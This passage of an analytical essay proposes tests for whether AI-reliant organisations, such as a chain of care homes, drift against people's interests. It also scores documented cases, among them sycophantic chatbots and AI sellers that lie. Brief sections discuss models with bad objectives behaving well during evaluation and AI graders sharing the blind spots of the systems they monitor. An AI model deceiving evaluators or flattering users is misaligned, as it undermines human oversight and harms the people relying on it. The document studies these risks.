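| Error | The harm stops once someone fixes the fault, and does not come back |
| An aim the company had before AI | Older records show the same pull, and so do similar companies that use little AI |
| Outside causes, such as a shortage of carers | Homes suffer about equally, however much AI they use |
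| Divergence through working with AI | The harm returns after people leave or fix it, mainly in homes that rely on AI |

An old aim can hurt residents as much as a new one, but removing the software would not remove it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar separation for much larger disasters, distinguishing AI with bad objectives from harmful use by people, organisational failure and competition. It also points out that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not support the whole chain. In the care homes, evidence that residents are lonelier is not evidence that the company keeps returning them to that state.

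### Making the claim specific

A claim about a group's goal can fit the facts and still be uninformative, like Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay where it is. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that any system's behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would differ between at least two sets of circumstances.

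*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside an AI model. If so, no test can prove that the company has a goal. But people who disagree about what a goal is can still agree on whether short shifts came back after head office banned them. The objection is stronger when two goals, such as low costs and few complaints, fit the same records. An investigator should then find a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour.

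### Replace the people

Investigators should first check whether the harm outlasts the people who seem to be causing it. This requires records of who managed each home, when they left, and the rotas before and after. Retirements are more useful here than resignations in protest, because a manager who resigns in protest may leave a home that was already getting worse. If new managers arrive wanting long shifts and the rotas still drift back to short ones, that is evidence of divergence. The managers' own choices are a better explanation if each home's rotas change with its manager.

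Head office may hire people who think alike, so the new managers should have different priorities on record. The company could also change the software in some homes while keeping the managers. If the drift continues after both kinds of replacement, neither the managers nor that particular program can explain it alone. An aim that the company had before AI would also persist, so older records need to be checked too.

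### Ask people who know the outcomes

Investigators could also give managers, carers, residents and families an accurate account of what has changed, including what residents have lost, and ask whether they approve. They would need separate answers from each group, along with any priorities people recorded before the software arrived. For residents with severe dementia, they would have to rely on relatives and careful observation. If most people reject the outcome and the company keeps producing it, that is evidence of divergence. If they understand the alternatives and still prefer the present arrangement, that is evidence against divergence, although using the software may have changed their preferences.

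Signatures are a poor substitute for these answers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a promotion that Starbucks ran in South Korea in May 2026. It advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. Staff had reportedly asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without anyone approving it. An investigator who counted signatures would still have found seven people in favour. This was probably an error rather than divergence, since the company lost customers and dismissed its chief executive.

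### Try to correct it

If a harmful outcome keeps coming back after people correct it, chance and simple error become much less likely explanations. To detect this pattern, an investigator needs the date and purpose of each correction, measurements for many months afterwards, and a log of later changes. For example, head office might set a minimum shift length. If shifts shorten again through exceptions, software updates and new job descriptions, although nobody has decided to drop the rule, that is evidence of divergence. It is evidence against divergence if shifts still meet the minimum after head office has stopped paying attention.

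Klarna, a financial technology company, offers a real example of correction. According to Chin and colleagues, it reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people took eleven on average. Klarna cut its workforce, and service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company started hiring people again. The rehiring is weak evidence against divergence, because bad service also costs money, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

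A correction can also fail because people no longer know how to carry it out. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which participants worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of the fraction problems in the test, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Managers who have forgotten how to staff a long shift might return to the software's rotas even if the hybrid doesn't favour low costs. The company should therefore retrain its managers before it draws conclusions from a failed correction.

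Chin and colleagues suggest introducing AI the way one might promote an employee, in small steps that the organisation can reverse. If the software does badly with more responsibility, the organisation takes some of it back. Each attempt to do so would also show whether it can still change direction.

### See which units grow

Divergence can spread without anyone changing their mind if the homes that protect residents least receive the most money. Investigators would need several years of data on each home's growth, budget and protection of residents, and on which practices other homes copied. If less protective homes expand faster after allowing for local demand and prices, that is evidence of divergence. It is evidence against divergence if protective homes do equally well or better.

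In Mohseni's model, harmful variants spread when the expected sanction is too small. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds two conditions from a different model, in which people and AI systems support each other's survival. Selection favours no alignment at all if people are too inaccurate in directing their support to aligned systems. Even if they are perfectly accurate, it favours none if AI can restore itself well enough compared with people's capacity to do so. For the company, this suggests checking whether money for good care reaches the homes that provide it.

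The effect can be slow. Suppose the company's beds are split evenly between protective homes, which grow by 2% a year, and harsh homes, which grow by 6%. The harsh homes would have 55% of the beds after five years and 60% after ten, so a one-year study would probably miss the shift. Faster growth explains only how a harmful practice spreads, so an investigator would still need to check whether the company resists attempts to reverse it.

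### Track output and well-being together

Finally, an investigator can check whether output rises while people's lives get worse as an organisation relies more on AI. In a chain of care homes, for example, the data should include output, several aspects of well-being, and a measure of reliance, such as the share of the AI's rotas that managers accept unchanged. If output rises and well-being falls most in the homes where reliance grows most, that is evidence of divergence. If both rise, or well-being falls by the same amount everywhere, that is evidence against it.

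*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a hypothetical service company that uses AI to redesign about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, less financial security and less contact with their teams. This might count as a success in an ordinary business review, but Ruan and colleagues would require the company to redesign the work and measure again.

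A real experiment measured something similar in individuals. People spent three weeks using chatbots that varied in how sycophantic they were. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person but more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that measured only return visits would have counted this as an improvement.

### Compare organisations that use less AI

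All these tests need a comparison with similar organisations that use less AI. Suppose twenty of the care homes start using the software in January and the other twenty wait a year. Residents' average well-being falls from 70 to 62 in the first group and from 70 to 65 in the second. The software's estimated effect is the first group's extra fall of 3 points, because something else probably caused the 5-point fall that both groups share.

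Ruan and colleagues propose a staggered introduction of this kind over twelve months, with the later units as a temporary comparison group. The company should choose the order at random, because if struggling homes get the software first, their residents might have done worse even without it. The waiting homes may also change before their turn, for instance because head office already judges them against the faster ones. Including homes from another company would help reveal this.

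The other tests need the same comparison. If head office's minimum shift length fails just as often in homes that use little AI, working with AI is probably not why short shifts keep coming back.

### What if the drift began before AI?

Many institutions served people badly long before they used AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing laws and public opinion at the expense of people's health. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. A critic could therefore argue that it is a mistake to blame AI when institutions neglect people.

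This objection is strong against comparing the present with an imagined past in which institutions worked well, but weaker against comparing it with the earlier trend. If residents' well-being was already falling by 2 points a year and still is, the software has not sped up the decline. If it now falls by 5 points a year, the extra 3 need explaining. Even this comparison can mislead when a company had already cut care to the legal minimum, because well-being may have little further to fall.

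AI might also make an old aim harder to change. Suppose an inspector's criticism used to improve the company's rotas for five years, but since the software arrived it improves them for only five weeks. The company has always wanted low costs, but people used to be able to limit what it did to achieve them. Investigators would miss this change if they measured only whether the rotas favoured low costs, so they should also compare how long corrections lasted before and after the software arrived.

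### How much should a finding change one's mind?

A finding is strong evidence for divergence only if it would be much less likely without divergence. Suppose an investigator starts by giving divergence a 10% probability, and then learns that residents' well-being has fallen. She thinks this would happen 60% of the time if the company had diverged and 40% of the time otherwise. The new probability is

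(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06/0.42 ≈ 14%.

The table applies the same calculation to other findings, starting from 10% each time.

| Finding | Likelihood if the company has diverged | Likelihood otherwise | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being falls | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| A correction repeatedly comes undone | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| The correction lasts | 50% | 95% | 6% |
| Well-being falls and the correction repeatedly comes undone | 30% | 2% | 63% |

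The last row assumes that the two findings are independent once we know whether the company has diverged, but they may not be. For example, a cut in public funding could make residents unhappy and also make longer shifts unaffordable.

All the likelihoods are invented, and the 5% hides a serious problem. A company that wanted low costs before AI might undo corrections just as often as one that has diverged. Suppose the investigator gives this old aim a 30% probability at the start, and leaves 60% for misuse, error and outside causes. If corrections come undone half the time under the old aim and 5% of the time under the other rivals, the probability of divergence rises only to

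0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.03) ≈ 22%.

The old aim becomes the most likely explanation, at 65%. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator would need older records or a comparison with companies that use less AI.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 1% instead of 10%, and the likelihoods are the original ones, a correction that repeatedly comes undone raises the probability to only about 9%.

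### Measures already on offer

Several groups have proposed measures that could help with these tests. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals are compatible. They apply these conditions to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as a whole.

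Chin and colleagues' approach can help show who has lost control and how. In the care homes, head office may have a lot of control over costs, while managers can no longer choose their priorities and residents can no longer decide when to get up. But Chin and colleagues say their definition takes no view on whether a goal is good, so a company could control its affairs perfectly and still make its residents miserable.

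Ruan and colleagues measure flourishing more directly. They propose six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being) and combine surveys with data such as sickness absence and participation in community groups. Their "return on flourishing" is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent on it.

A single score can hide a serious loss. Suppose a resident scores 6 out of 10 on all six dimensions. Lower fees raise her financial score to 9, while short shifts reduce her relational score to 3. Her average is still 6. Some researchers use a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores, but here it falls only from 6 to about 5.7. Ruan and colleagues therefore also set a minimum for each dimension and reject unacceptable losses for any group. With a minimum of 5, her relational score would rule out the new rota.

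They accept that nobody has yet validated their framework in a field trial or worked out the right weights. Some of the data is also ambiguous, since greater use of support services may mean people are in more distress or help has become easier to get. They would eventually like AI systems to pursue flourishing scores as well as profit. Goodhart's law would then apply to those scores too, so the company would need a separate measure to check the result.

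Other proposals track how much systems depend on people. Mohseni proposes measuring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still requires human work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures could give an early warning, but they don't show whether people are worse off. For example, software might make most of a hospital's scheduling decisions and leave nurses more time for patients. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging whether a system is aligned, and they list how to distinguish helpful support from harmful displacement as an open research question.

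Fujimoto and Benz say that research on military AI also still needs a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. They suggest that once it has one, long-term studies might detect disempowerment early.

Estimates of how fast organisations lose skills are no more settled. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, which would halve it in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3%, which would halve capacity in about 23 years, to 15%, which would do so in just over four. It bases the 8% figure partly on a study that found people relying on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill each month. Even 10% a month would remove 72% of the skill in a year, so the 8% figure is better treated as an assumption than as a measurement.

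### When AI grades itself

Organisations will probably use AI to collect and judge much of this evidence, because it can read every rota and complaint. The danger is that the AI judging the evidence will miss the same problems as the AI it is checking.

Suppose a good inspector would find nothing wrong in 20% of companies that had diverged and 80% of those that had not. A clean report from her would reduce the probability of divergence from 10% to about 3%. If an AI grader learned what good care looks like from the company's own records, it might give a clean report 80% of the time whether or not the company had diverged. A clean report from the grader would then leave the probability at 10%, however many records it had read.

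Mohseni's advice to draw monitors from outside the population they watch is sensible but hard to carry out. Chin and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language model services that businesses used through programming interfaces in 2025. Two companies with different software suppliers may therefore depend on the same underlying model. People should check a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's grades, and the company should not be able to choose the sample.

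Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable model with bad objectives may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The paper also notes that most evidence of scheming by AI models is limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

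AI is also a poor substitute for asking people how they are. Chin and colleagues mention reports that opinion polls became less accurate when AI simulations replaced real respondents. A company could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot to predict what its residents would say.

### How the observed cases score

In the table below, "for" and "against" mean evidence for and against divergence. Every score is weak or mixed because each case lacks something a strong test needs, such as a comparison with less AI, a long follow-up or a way to rule out an older aim as the explanation. No case tests whether the hybrid would keep the same direction if the people in it were replaced.

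| Case | People replaced | Informed endorsement | Correction | Growth | Output and well-being | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained to win over shoppers, voters and readers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Persuasion and most measured harms rose together |
| Models trained to haggle for profit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Sellers gained at buyers' expense |
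| Agents choosing memes | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Weakly against | Not tested | Moderation did not reduce harmful choices, but these earned less |
| AI sellers with reputations to protect | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed | Weakly against | Not tested | Penalties reduced lying only when sellers also got reminders |
| German petrol stations | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Margins rose where both local rivals adopted pricing software |
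| RealPage's rent software | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Tenants probably paid more, and the settlement's effect is unknown |
| Twitter's ranking | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly for | Users liked its choices overall, but not its political ones |
| Maven and the Minab strike | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Leaders chose the tempo, and nobody has shown whether a slowdown would last |
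| Everyday conversations with Claude | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Sharma and colleagues found high approval except where users regretted what they had done |
| People judging faces with a biased program | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Their judgements shifted, but the researchers did not follow them over time |
| Delegated die rolls | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | A specific ban worked better than general reminders |
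| The brain-interface copilot | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Users reached their targets faster, but researchers chose the targets |
| Deep brain stimulation | Not tested | Weakly against | Weakly against | Not tested | Not tested | One patient chose stimulation while it was off, and another's old tastes returned without it |
| The software firm that doubled its output | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Human review became less common, but nobody measured well-being |
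| OpenAI's flattering update | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly against | Not tested | Not tested | OpenAI began to withdraw it within days |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Both stopped some risky work, but only for a time |
| Klarna's customer service | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly against | Not tested | Weakly for | Service got worse as AI took over, and the company hired people again |
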